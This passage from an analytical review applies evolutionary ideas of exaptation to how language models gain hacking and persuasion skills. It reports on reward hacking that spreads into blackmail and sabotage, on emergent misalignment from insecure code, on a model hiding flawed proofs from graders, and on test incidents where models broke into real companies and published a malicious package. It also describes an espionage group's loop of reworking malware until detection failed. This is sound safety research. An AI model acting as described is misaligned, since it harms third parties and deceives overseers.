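Together, these experiments suggest that later training relies heavily on what pretraining built. But the models are fairly small, with at most 32 billion weights in the study by Harrasse and colleagues. Longer reinforcement learning gives a model more chances to combine old steps into new skills, so the balance may differ in the largest models.

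### Whether latent uses can be predicted

A skill's training purpose may help tell us which latent uses it has, even if exaptations arise at random with respect to their later effects, as Gould and Vrba claim. They compared exaptations to mutations, which biologists call random because they don't occur in order to meet a future need. Some mutations are still much more common than others. In the same way, selection can lack foresight and still make some latent uses more likely than others.

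Barve and Wagner found that a metabolic network was more likely to be able to live on a new food if few reactions separated that food from the one the network was selected for (a rank correlation of −0.42). Networks selected for one sugar tended to be able to live on other sugars. The relationship was noisy, though. Serine and N-acetylneuraminate are both two reactions away from acetate, yet 89.6% of the networks selected for acetate could live on serine and only 6% on N-acetylneuraminate. And although a cell can turn glucose into glucose-6-phosphate in one reaction, 22.8% of the networks selected for glucose couldn't live on glucose-6-phosphate, because they processed glucose by another route.

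Networks with the same history also differed in which extra foods they could use. In an average pair of glucose networks, both could use only about 32% of the extra foods that at least one could use. Someone who knew only that selection had favoured living on glucose could reasonably guess which other foods were likely, but would have to test each network to find out which ones it could use.

The same probably holds for language models. A developer who trains a model to repair code should expect it to be better at finding ways to attack code than at persuading people, because repairing code shares more steps with attacking it. But developers can't predict every latent use from a model's purpose alone, and two models with the same purpose may differ. "Predicting text" is an especially poor guide because it covers almost every activity people write about.

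Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, points out that developers can forecast a larger model's overall prediction error, but not necessarily which abilities it will gain. Nolfi also suggests that models trained only on human text may acquire no kind of ability that humans lack, although they might perform better than humans. If so, testers could at least start from a list of human abilities. Nolfi does not extend this limit to systems that learn by trial and error, such as AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Companies now train language models partly by trial and error too, so testers can't rely on such a list.

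Searching for new uses can work when the possibilities are known. *Network-level architecture and the evolutionary potential of underground metabolism* used a computer model of the weak side reactions of *E. coli*'s enzymes to predict new ways for the bacteria to grow, and confirmed them in experiments across hundreds of nutrient environments. Dangerous-capability evaluations search AI models in a similar way, but no one has a complete list of the uses to test. Even Hosseini and Wagner's search of every possible network covered only ten foods.

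### What would settle it

To measure how much of a skill was latent, researchers could start with the base model and give it as much help as possible without teaching it the skill. They could try many prompts and steering vectors, for instance, while leaving the weights alone. They could then calculate the share of the later improvement that this help recovers:

share recovered = (helped base − base) / (trained − base)

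Suppose a base model breaks into 10% of simulated servers on its own, 40% with help, and 50% after training on repairs. Help alone produces three quarters of the improvement that training does, so the base model probably already had most of the ability that repair training seemed to add.

The help might itself teach the model something, especially if it comes from a trained copy. To check, researchers could give the same help to a model whose pretraining text contained no programming. If that model improved as much, the help would be supplying the skill. If it stayed near zero while the ordinary base model reached 40%, the skill must have come from pretraining. A low share would be harder to interpret, because the researchers might not have found the right kind of help.

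Researchers could also look for parts of the old skill inside the trained model. Ward and colleagues showed that adding a signal from the base model causes more backtracking. Removing that signal from the reasoning model would test how much its normal backtracking depends on the signal. If backtracking almost stopped, the signal would be essential to the new behaviour. If it continued much as before, fine-tuning must have built other ways to trigger backtracking or used other signals already in the base model.

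## Whether training rewarded the harmful use: hacking and persuasion

Even if a base model already has most of the skills needed for hacking, later training may also have rewarded breaking in. A developer therefore has to find out both how much of a skill the model already had and what the later training rewarded. It is easier to find out what was rewarded for hacking than for persuasion, because a grader can usually tell a patch from an attack but may not be able to tell a true explanation from a convincing falsehood.

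### Where Mythos Preview's hacking came from

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for these abilities. It attributes them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws. On this account, hacking was a latent use of skills that training favoured for other work.

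One example shows how closely the two activities overlap. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The code that handles incoming network messages checked the end of a range of numbers but not its start. If an attacker chose a start about two billion away from the expected value, the arithmetic overflowed, one number passed two checks that no number should be able to pass together, and the machine crashed. A programmer fixing the flaw would have to work out how this happens before adding the missing check.

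The improvement over earlier models was largest in building exploits. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control 29 more times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model, describes this test as 250 trials without some of the browser's usual defences, including its sandbox. Almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws. Across this test and a version without those two flaws, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

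Broader tests gave similar results. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, which contains 898 flaws that developers have since patched. Given two hours for each, Mythos Preview broke in through the intended flaw 157 times and Opus 4.6 did so 15 times. On 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview gained the ability to run any code in 21 cases. No other model tested in the same setup did this. Only one other model on the benchmark's scoreboard did so, in 2 cases and only with a proprietary scaffold, the software that runs a model and gives it tools.

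Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to use the model, so they may have found more flaws because they searched more. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

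A sudden gain in exploits, without a clear gain in finding flaws, could come from training on exploits or from general improvement. Building an exploit is a long task, so small gains at each step add up. The results of a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also suggest that general improvement could be enough. Sonnet did better on the Firefox test when the testers removed the two most exploitable flaws. After reading a few of its attempts, Anthropic suggested that Sonnet had recognised those flaws as promising but could not turn them into exploits, and that without them it explored others with more success. A model that picks the right flaw and then gets stuck may need to improve at only one stage to start succeeding. To find out whether Anthropic trained the model on exploits, we have to look at the training itself.

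### What the statement leaves open

The word "explicitly" does not rule out training that taught hacking without having it as a stated aim. In *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), Anthropic had described the hacking skills of earlier models as byproducts of building useful assistants, and said it no longer wanted to rely on byproducts. A small team had worked to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding flaws, patching them and testing simulated security systems for weaknesses. The team avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation or writing malware.

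If Anthropic continued this work with Mythos Preview, training deliberately rewarded finding flaws, and only the ability to exploit them was a byproduct. The April statement rules this out if "these capabilities" includes finding flaws, but not if it refers only to exploiting them.

Even training meant for defenders can reward a small attack, depending on how the grader checks the work. A model can easily invent a flaw, and one good way to prove a flaw is real is to supply an input that crashes the program. When Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview, they had it finish with a report and a proof-of-concept exploit, and they used a tool that detects genuine memory errors. A training exercise that scored reports this way would reward the model for making programs fail. That is still far from rewarding a break-in, which also requires turning the crash into control of the machine.

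The *System Card* describes the training data only in general terms, as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Anthropic then trained the model toward the values in its published constitution for Claude. We can't tell from this description how many exercises involved security, or whether any grader gave credit for a working exploit. The pretraining data presumably also included published accounts of exploits.

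The *System Card* reports that Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions to reach the internet, and in about 0.01% it succeeded and downloaded data that let it shortcut the task. A wider group of actions, such as reaching a command line from an interface that was not supposed to offer one, appeared in about 0.2% of episodes.

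These were small break-ins that nobody had assigned. If the grader checked only the final answer, a successful escape could earn full reward, and training would have favoured it over an honest failure. The low rates suggest that reward never made escapes common. But a company can truthfully say it never set out to train a model to break in, even if it rewarded some break-ins.

Anthropic also compared the model before and after its later training. It took transcripts in which the trained model had misbehaved, cut each one just before the misconduct, and had both versions continue from there. Later training increased cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour the most, and modestly reduced deception and destructive actions. By searching the training data for phrases and commands typical of the misconduct, Anthropic traced some of the changes to data that had reinforced closely related behaviour.

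This is fairly direct evidence that training rewarded some misconduct, though the comparison has two weaknesses. The transcripts came from the trained model and were chosen because it had misbehaved, which would tend to make later training look worse. Anthropic also points out that it is hard to say what a pretrained model would naturally do in the middle of a coding session. The comparison measured only propensities, so it shows that training made the model more likely to cheat, but not where the model learned to take over a browser.

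### The same code, written for different reasons

Outsiders can't rerun Mythos Preview's training, but they can run small experiments in which they choose every training example. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help and the answer was code with an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new tasks, as the researchers expected.

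Betley and colleagues did not expect the fine-tuned model's answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They had another model rate the answers for harm. On a selected set of eight questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Its answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans and advice to a user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

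Two control groups help show what caused the misalignment. Models trained on the same requests but with secure code in the answers did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Another group trained on the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. These models did not become broadly misaligned either.

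Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model's behaviour depends on the intention that the examples imply. Secretly giving a customer unsafe code is malicious or careless, but supplying it to a teacher is helpful. A model that learns to predict the malicious answers may become more like a malicious person in general. In a third control, the researchers trained models to comply with harmful requests. The models complied but didn't show the same broad misalignment, so willingness to help with harm seems to be a different propensity.

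Fine-tuning favoured insecure code, and the model also began giving violent advice, although none of the 6,000 examples recommended murder. Similarly, a gene that influences several traits can spread a trait that selection never favoured. Betley and colleagues review evidence for a mechanism of this kind. Researchers at OpenAI found a "toxic persona" feature inside a model. Training on tasks like writing insecure code strengthened the feature, which was then active on unrelated questions. The basis for this behaviour seems to come from pretraining, because a base model with no safety training also became misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. In the terms used for biology, the violent advice was an effect of this training, even though the training was itself harmful.

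The control models trained on legitimate requests later showed some misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) asked these models the same questions in wording that resembled their training, with a note about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with almost none with the ordinary wording. Models trained on secure code gave almost none with either wording. GPT-4o trained on legitimate requests gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time, so the original conclusion holds up well for the model that Betley and colleagues used. For GPT-4.1, the legitimate reason seems to have confined most of the misalignment to certain contexts without eliminating it.

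Dubiński and colleagues found the same kind of hidden propensity after training GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate was 25% when it had to write its answers as Python strings. A tester who used only ordinary questions could easily have concluded that the training had done no harm.

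### Cheating that spreads

These models learned by imitating examples that researchers had written or selected. In reinforcement learning, a model may discover bad behavior on its own, and the grader may mistakenly reward it. Reward hacking means using a trick that scores well in training but defeats the purpose of the task, such as deleting a test instead of fixing the program.

Developers describe this as a routine problem. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, says that agents that were supposed to repair a fault sometimes installed a later version of the software and read its source, or downloaded the official fix. The developer responded by having a "hack agent" attack the training tasks until it could find no more exploits. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes 305 fixes to 114 collections of training tasks in one project. Some of the tasks were broken, but others leaked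 the names of hidden tests or left a reference solution where the model could find it. Until the developers fixed such a leak, training rewarded the model for exploiting it as well as for repairing code.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid gave models information about possible hacks, then trained them on coding tasks from the company's real training that were vulnerable to those hacks. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the findings. The models learned to cheat, and they also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety research. The researchers then repeated the training with a prompt that presented cheating as acceptable, a method known as inoculation prompting. The models still cheated, but they did not develop the other harmful behaviours.

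Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave the model 103 programming problems with tests altered to be wrong, so an honest solution could not pass. They also gave it hints about tricks, such as ending the program before any test ran. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so in nearly every attempt. The researchers then tested for misconduct in unrelated situations. In one, the model could blackmail someone to stop the company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

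Misconduct rose as the models began to cheat, and it did not rise in runs where the models never learned to cheat. Something else could still have caused the rise, so the most important comparison is with models trained on a version of the tasks in which Jose and Stastny had blocked the tricks. Those models remained much better behaved, which is good evidence that the rewarded cheating caused the wider misconduct.

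The inoculated models complicate this conclusion. They earned reward for the same tricks, but their scores for misconduct were close to those of models that had never cheated. Their training differed from that of the other cheating models only in a line of the prompt, which told them that passing the tests was their only goal and that hacking counted as aligned behaviour. Someone who knew every action that earned reward, but hadn't seen the prompts, could not have predicted which models would go on to frame a colleague. The experiments on insecure code also imply that to find out what training favoured, we have to know how it presented the conduct as well as whether it rewarded it.

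A model's stated attitude to reward hacking doesn't determine how much it misbehaves, either. Jose and Stastny also trained models on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The models then spoke approvingly of hacking and defended it in debate. But after reinforcement learning they scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, worse than the 0.25 to 0.36 of models that had cheated without being trained on the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's association between hacking and misalignment, which they were meant to break.

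The size of the effect varies widely. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated Anthropic's study with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Most of the models learned to cheat, but wider misconduct was inconsistent. One small model framed a colleague in 65% of tests but tried to disrupt a monitoring system in only 4%. A larger model became less misaligned than before in one version of the experiment. Inoculation showed no measurable benefit, but when a reader asked about this, Golechha and colleagues agreed that their data were too noisy to say much about it.

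Inoculation may also work partly by tying the behavior to the prompt. In an experiment in *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When the model had generated the training answers itself, as it would in reinforcement learning, it later gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of the test questions if the prompt was present, and to none under prompts with a similar or opposite meaning. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that two small models cheated in nearly every attempt when a sentence added to the training prompt drew attention to the loophole, and almost stopped when the researchers removed that sentence, so the benefit lasts only while the sentence is left out.

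Mythos Preview's training contained some of the same elements. In one episode, a fault in the exercise left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. While it was planning this, a feature that Anthropic associates with guilt over wrongdoing became active. Anthropic worried that rewarding the model for something it represented as wrong might encourage worse conduct elsewhere, through the same mechanism as emergent misalignment.

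The skill of hacking and the propensity to use it can therefore have different histories. A company could reward a model for thousands of attacks clearly presented as authorised security tests. Its hacking skill would then be an adaptation, but the model might rarely attack anything without permission. Another model might never be given hacking exercises, but be rewarded whenever it escaped a restricted environment to finish its work. Its ability to exploit a browser might still be a byproduct of learning to code, but training would have directly favoured its habit of ignoring restrictions. Anthropic's statement is about the skill, so even if it is accurate, it doesn't show where the habit came from.

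### What makes a model persuasive

Researchers can measure persuasion by asking people their opinions before and after a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Each model tried to persuade people to take a given position on a political issue. They measured the effect as the difference in average opinion, in percentage points, between these people and a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

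Even when told only to be as persuasive as possible, models moved opinion by an average of 8.3 points. The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, raised the effect to 10.6 points. Telling models to appeal to moral values worked less well than the basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing used to train them. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two methods aimed specifically at persuasion. They fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, but this added only 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from zero. They also trained a separate model, called a reward model, to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's mind. At every turn the persuading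 model wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one to send. This added 2.3 points on open models. The smallest open model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as a version of the much larger GPT-4o.

The successful method left the persuading model unchanged and used a reward model only to choose among its replies, so the more persuasive replies were already within its range. This is strong evidence of a latent use. Before anyone aimed at persuasion, the small model already had about two thirds of its eventual effect, and the rest came from choosing well among its replies. For the commercial models, this selection added only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies varied less.

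But we can't conclude that the commercial models learned to persuade only as a side effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were probably about the same size, yet the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. That is more than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing. The difference presumably came from OpenAI's later training, which the researchers couldn't observe.

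Models tended to be less accurate when they were more persuasive. The researchers used a model to check the claims and validated its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of claims across all the models as accurate. When the later GPT-4o was told to supply information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised it by 4.9 points, without making the models noticeably more persuasive.

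These figures might mean that falsehoods persuade people, or that models make more mistakes when they produce more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one model to use fabricated information. It made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, they found no evidence that more false claims increased persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. In Sober's terms, the reward model selected for dense information, and there was selection of falsehoods but not for them. The fabrication test isn't conclusive, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

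### When the evaluator is the one who is misled

That experiment rewarded persuasion directly, because the reward was a change in someone's opinion. Companies more often reward answers that people approve of. Approval seems a better target because people generally prefer correct answers, but it is less reliable when they can't tell which answers are correct.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a share q of questions. An evaluator approves right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. The average reward is

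R = q·a + (1 − q)·b

The model can increase its reward by being right more often, which raises q, or by making its wrong answers more convincing, which raises b. Suppose the questions are hard, so q = 0.4, and a hurried evaluator approves 90% of right answers (a = 0.9) and 50% of wrong ones (b = 0.5). The average reward is then 0.66. Raising q by 0.1 adds 0.04, while raising b by 0.1 adds 0.06, so training rewards misleading the evaluator more than being right more often. If the evaluator approves only 10% of wrong answers, being right is rewarded more, because raising q by 0.1 adds 0.08 and raising b by 0.1 still adds 0.06.

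The formula doesn't show which change is easier for the model to learn. If finding the right answer requires knowledge the model lacks, it may learn to sound convincing first. In 2024, Wen and colleagues reported that models trained on human approval learned to convince evaluators of wrong answers. Those models are now old, but the incentive remains wherever an evaluator can't check the work.

Mythos Preview's *System Card* describes conduct that training may have rewarded. An early version of the model tended to claim it had completed steps that it had not, and in difficult mathematics it sometimes submitted proofs it knew were wrong. Models often fail at these tasks, and a grader may struggle to find the error. In a small number of training episodes, Anthropic also found signs that the model was considering how a grader would score its work, although its written reasoning did not mention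 this. In one case it considered how to keep the grader from noticing what it had done. This evidence doesn't establish that reward produced the conduct, because the model could also have learned to bluff from pretraining text. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would have to compare models trained with graders that catch bad proofs to models trained with graders that miss them.

If approval did produce the model's skill at making wrong answers convincing, "co-option" would be the wrong diagnosis, because the use is not new. The model would be misleading users in the same way it misled the evaluators who approved its answers during training. A developer would therefore find no moment when someone turned the skill to harm.

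Misleading answers are still not quite an adaptation, because training selects for convincing answers, and a true answer that is equally convincing earns the same reward. Errors persist when evaluators miss them. The exception is when a model learns tricks that work only on wrong answers, such as hiding a gap in a proof. A correct proof has no gap to hide, so if the trick becomes more common because it wins approval, training has selected for deceiving the evaluator.

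Whether training rewarded harmful persuasion depends on the particular use. If a political campaign takes a model that learned to explain things clearly and uses it to promote a policy, the campaign has co-opted the skill. If a model persuades its users to accept bad work, and its evaluators rewarded it for doing the same to them, the use hasn't changed. The later GPT-4o could fit either case. OpenAI's raters may have preferred detailed, confident answers without checking the details. If so, training had already rewarded both the model's greater persuasiveness and some of its errors, and a campaign using the model would have changed only the topic.

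## Who or what turns a skill to harm

When a campaign uses a model's skill at explaining things to spread propaganda, people choose the new use, but nobody chose to use feathers for flight. Buss and colleagues complained that Gould blurred this difference, and they ask what caused the co-opting in every supposed exaptation. Feathers came to be used for flight because natural selection favoured birds with more aerodynamic feathers and with the muscles and eyesight to use them. People use their hands to play tennis because they want to meet others, compete for status or look better, and a hand that evolved for other kinds of gripping happens to suit a racket.

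Buss and colleagues therefore want anyone who claims an exaptation to specify three things:

- the original adaptation or by-product
- the cause of the co-option, such as natural selection or a human motive
- the new function, if there is one, and how it helps the organism survive or reproduce

Buss and colleagues use the example of religion, which Gould had listed among the by-products of a large brain. Someone who calls religion an exaptation has to name the mental abilities behind it, explain what turned them to religion, and show how religion helped people leave descendants. Researchers can then test each part. Buss and colleagues think that without these details, the claim is no better than the "just-so stories" that Gould accused other biologists of telling.

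Larson, Stephens and colleagues (2013), in *Exapting Exaptation*, make the cause of the co-option part of the definition of exaptation. They observe that the term caught on in the history of technology, where the change of use is easier to see, but not in evolutionary biology. Engineers developed the magnetron for radar and later used it to heat food. When tractors replaced horses on French farms in the 1960s, farmers fastened their gates with the old horseshoes. Natural selection usually acts on a trait through several pressures at once, and their importance shifts gradually, so biologists can seldom say when one use gave way to another. Larson and colleagues would keep "exaptation" for deliberate reassignment and use "adaptation" for everything that blind selection produces. By their definition, feathers, the example that made "exaptation" famous, are an adaptation for flight.

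A criminal who knowingly uses a programmer's assistant for burglary fits this definition well. A faulty grader that happens to reward break-ins doesn't fit, because nobody intended the result. It is unclear whether the definition covers a model that breaks into the wrong company while trying to finish its work, because we would first have to decide whether the model intended anything.

### Three candidates

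A user, later training, or the model itself in pursuit of a task could turn an AI skill to harm. The first case is roughly misuse, in which a person directs an AI system to cause harm. The last is roughly misalignment, in which harmful conduct comes from what the model itself pursues or disregards, without any user wanting harm. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) drew a similar distinction in August 2026, between people who deliberately misuse models and agents that "take unintended action beyond their authorized scope".

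UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. The definition doesn't specify whose intention counts. If a model helps a spy, it does something its user intends but its developer forbids, so the same episode could be both misuse and an alignment failure. Asking where the wish for harm came from usually gives a clearer answer.

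Later training can involve misuse or misalignment. A criminal might misuse a model by training it on successful attacks, or a developer might accidentally reward cheating and produce a misaligned model. In both cases, a user or the model still has to act afterwards. Training can therefore contribute to the same harmful episode as a user's request or the model's own persistence, because it made the model ready to do harm.

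### A user with a list of targets

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was run by a group Anthropic calls GTG-20006, whose methods and targets it considers consistent with Russian state espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including government ministries, embassies and defence companies. It stole a drone maker's proprietary software and spent several days working out how the product was built.

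Part of this work closely resembled fixing code that fails a test, with security products serving as the test. AI agents checked whether any of these products detected the group's malicious software. If one did, the agents changed the program, rebuilt it and tried again until none did. The human operators stepped in mainly to revise the agents' instructions.

The operators co-opted the model's original skill, writing and fixing programs, to hide software that stole secrets. The original skill is the least certain part of this account, because Anthropic had deliberately trained at least one earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in defensive security work. The model's propensity to help also played a part, since it had to comply, but the plan and the wish for harm clearly came from the operators.

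### Four exercises that reached real systems

Nobody wanted to cause harm in the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. Each happened in a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Irregular, an outside partner, built all four exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The prompts did not specify which systems were off limits. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in released products.

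In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get the flag from its intended target, then found a real company with nearly the same name and attacked it. In the most aggressive run, it copied users' data and deleted an account.

Claude Mythos 5 read that the fictional company's staff would install a certain software package, which did not yet exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. This required an email address, so it tried one provider after another, looked for a phone number to register with, and searched for money to pay for one. After it published the package, fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes these systems all belonged to security companies checking new packages for malware. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that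 company's database.

An internal research model lost its target partway through a competition because the machine was set to shut down after 24 hours. The model searched nearby network addresses, assumed the machines it found were other competitors' targets, and broke into a real company's system. It stopped after recognising the company's name.

The fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the exercise, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times during the run. It also got into an outside party's machine and read one person's private information.

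Anthropic found three of the incidents in July and the fourth in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Such incidents are rare, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no similar opportunity, so we can't infer from the count how often a model would do this if it could.

### From operational failure to biased reasoning

At first Anthropic mostly blamed the set-up. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In the prompt, the models were instructed to break in and told that there was no internet. Such exercises often contain realistic details, so a model could arguably mistake a real company for part of one. Anthropic saw no model pursuing a goal of its own, and it was encouraged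 that the newest of the three models had stopped when it recognised a real target. But it still thought Mythos 5 had gone to unacceptable lengths.

On this account, the models' skill could become harmful without any cause in the models themselves. They followed the instructions for the exercise, and a configuration error let them reach real companies.

By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blamed two alignment problems as well as poor operational security. The September assessment calls the alignment problems biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, which means continuing a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. A model that keeps writing "this is a simulation" may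 have made an honest mistake, or it may be producing whatever conclusion lets it continue.

To tell these apart, Anthropic's researchers replayed the incidents by stopping a transcript at a chosen point, editing what the model had seen, and letting it continue many times. If the model's mistaken belief about its surroundings caused the attack, good evidence that the target was real should have stopped it.

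### What stopped each model

The researchers replayed Mythos 5's run from the moment before it committed to uploading the package, with and without added signs that it was on the real internet. The signs raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it took actions outside its permitted environment in about 45% of replays either way.

In replays where the latest output explicitly stated that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead with the upload by its original route. In 22% of them, it looked for a simulated way to do the upload instead. It seems to have needed proof that the target was real before it would stop, whereas a careful person would have wanted proof that the target wasn't real before continuing.

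The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each output from the incident by itself. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions during the incident. Part of this gap is reasonable, because the prompt had falsely told the original model that it had no internet access, and the copies weren't told this. But that false statement can't explain why the model's answers also depended on who would read them. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described their question as a private note that operators wouldn't see, and 13% of the time otherwise.

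Another experiment suggests that the model's own activity kept it going. The researchers inserted a user message restricting the model to the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when this reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When asked during the attack whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time, but it also claimed to have authorization 75% of the time. Adding a record of the company's registration therefore made almost no difference. The model acted against the target in 67% of replays with the record and 69% of unedited ones. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read information and changed nothing. An explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. So Opus 4.7 respected limits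 once it saw them but hardly ever looked for them, and it raised the question of ownership or permission in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays.

The research model was less cautious than it had seemed in July. When the researchers replayed the moment at which it had originally stopped, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but the original good outcome probably depended a lot on luck. But when the instructions offered a way to end a broken exercise without penalty, the model took it within four turns in every replay that started just after its target shut down. The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to leave, and a working exit command might have prevented that whole incident.

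Closing the internet connection would have prevented all four incidents, so the configuration error was certainly a cause. Testing whether the models mattered too requires comparing different models in much the same situation. Anthropic did this with a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Such a large difference is hard to attribute to the exercise.

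The rates are less reliable, because another model ran the simulation and was trying to provoke misconduct. In every run with severe harm, the tested model had written, correctly, that some part of the situation was fake. The experiment can't show how often the newer models would attack a company they had good reason to think was real.

### What training contributed

Since Mythos 5 was so much worse than its successors, Anthropic looked for the cause in its training. Its researchers used a model to flag training episodes in which Mythos 5 recognised a constraint and then argued its way past it. In the most common kind, it broke an instruction because the tests wouldn't check. Such episodes made up 3.4% of all episodes early in reinforcement learning, 1.7% midway and 2.0% late. The rate also fell for Mythos Preview and stayed roughly flat for three other models. If reward had favoured the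 habit overall, we would expect it to spread, according to the odds rule.

This is reasonable evidence that reinforcement learning did not create the habit, but it isn't conclusive. The flagged episodes were mild, and Anthropic is unsure how closely they relate to the incident. A few tasks could also have rewarded the habit without this showing in the average. Anthropic did find a group of faulty computer-use tasks, some of which had no proper solution. In these tasks, models justified reckless or dishonest acts by writing that the website was only a mock-up. In one training episode, Mythos 5 paid for a ticket with a colleague's card on the grounds that it was in a sandbox. Such acts also fell from about 0.65% of episodes in these tasks to 0.14%.

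In those tasks the model was right about the website. Anthropic suggests that models trained mostly in simulations may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. Training would have done little to correct that assumption, because it was nearly always true. The assumption became dangerous when combined with the idea that anything is acceptable in a simulation.

Omissions from training may have contributed more. Anthropic had a few exercises designed to teach limits, such as an impossible task in which only giving up earned a reward. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and another without them but with a new penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version more usable, safety tests showed only a small decline, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake.

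A later experiment supports this. Anthropic's researchers took a copy of the model saved midway through reinforcement learning, which scored an average of 5.2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning. Further training with a broader set of such exercises lowered the average to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Ordinary training was already weakening the tendency, and the extra exercises weakened it more. In this case, later training seems to have failed to remove a bad habit rather than turned a skill to harm.

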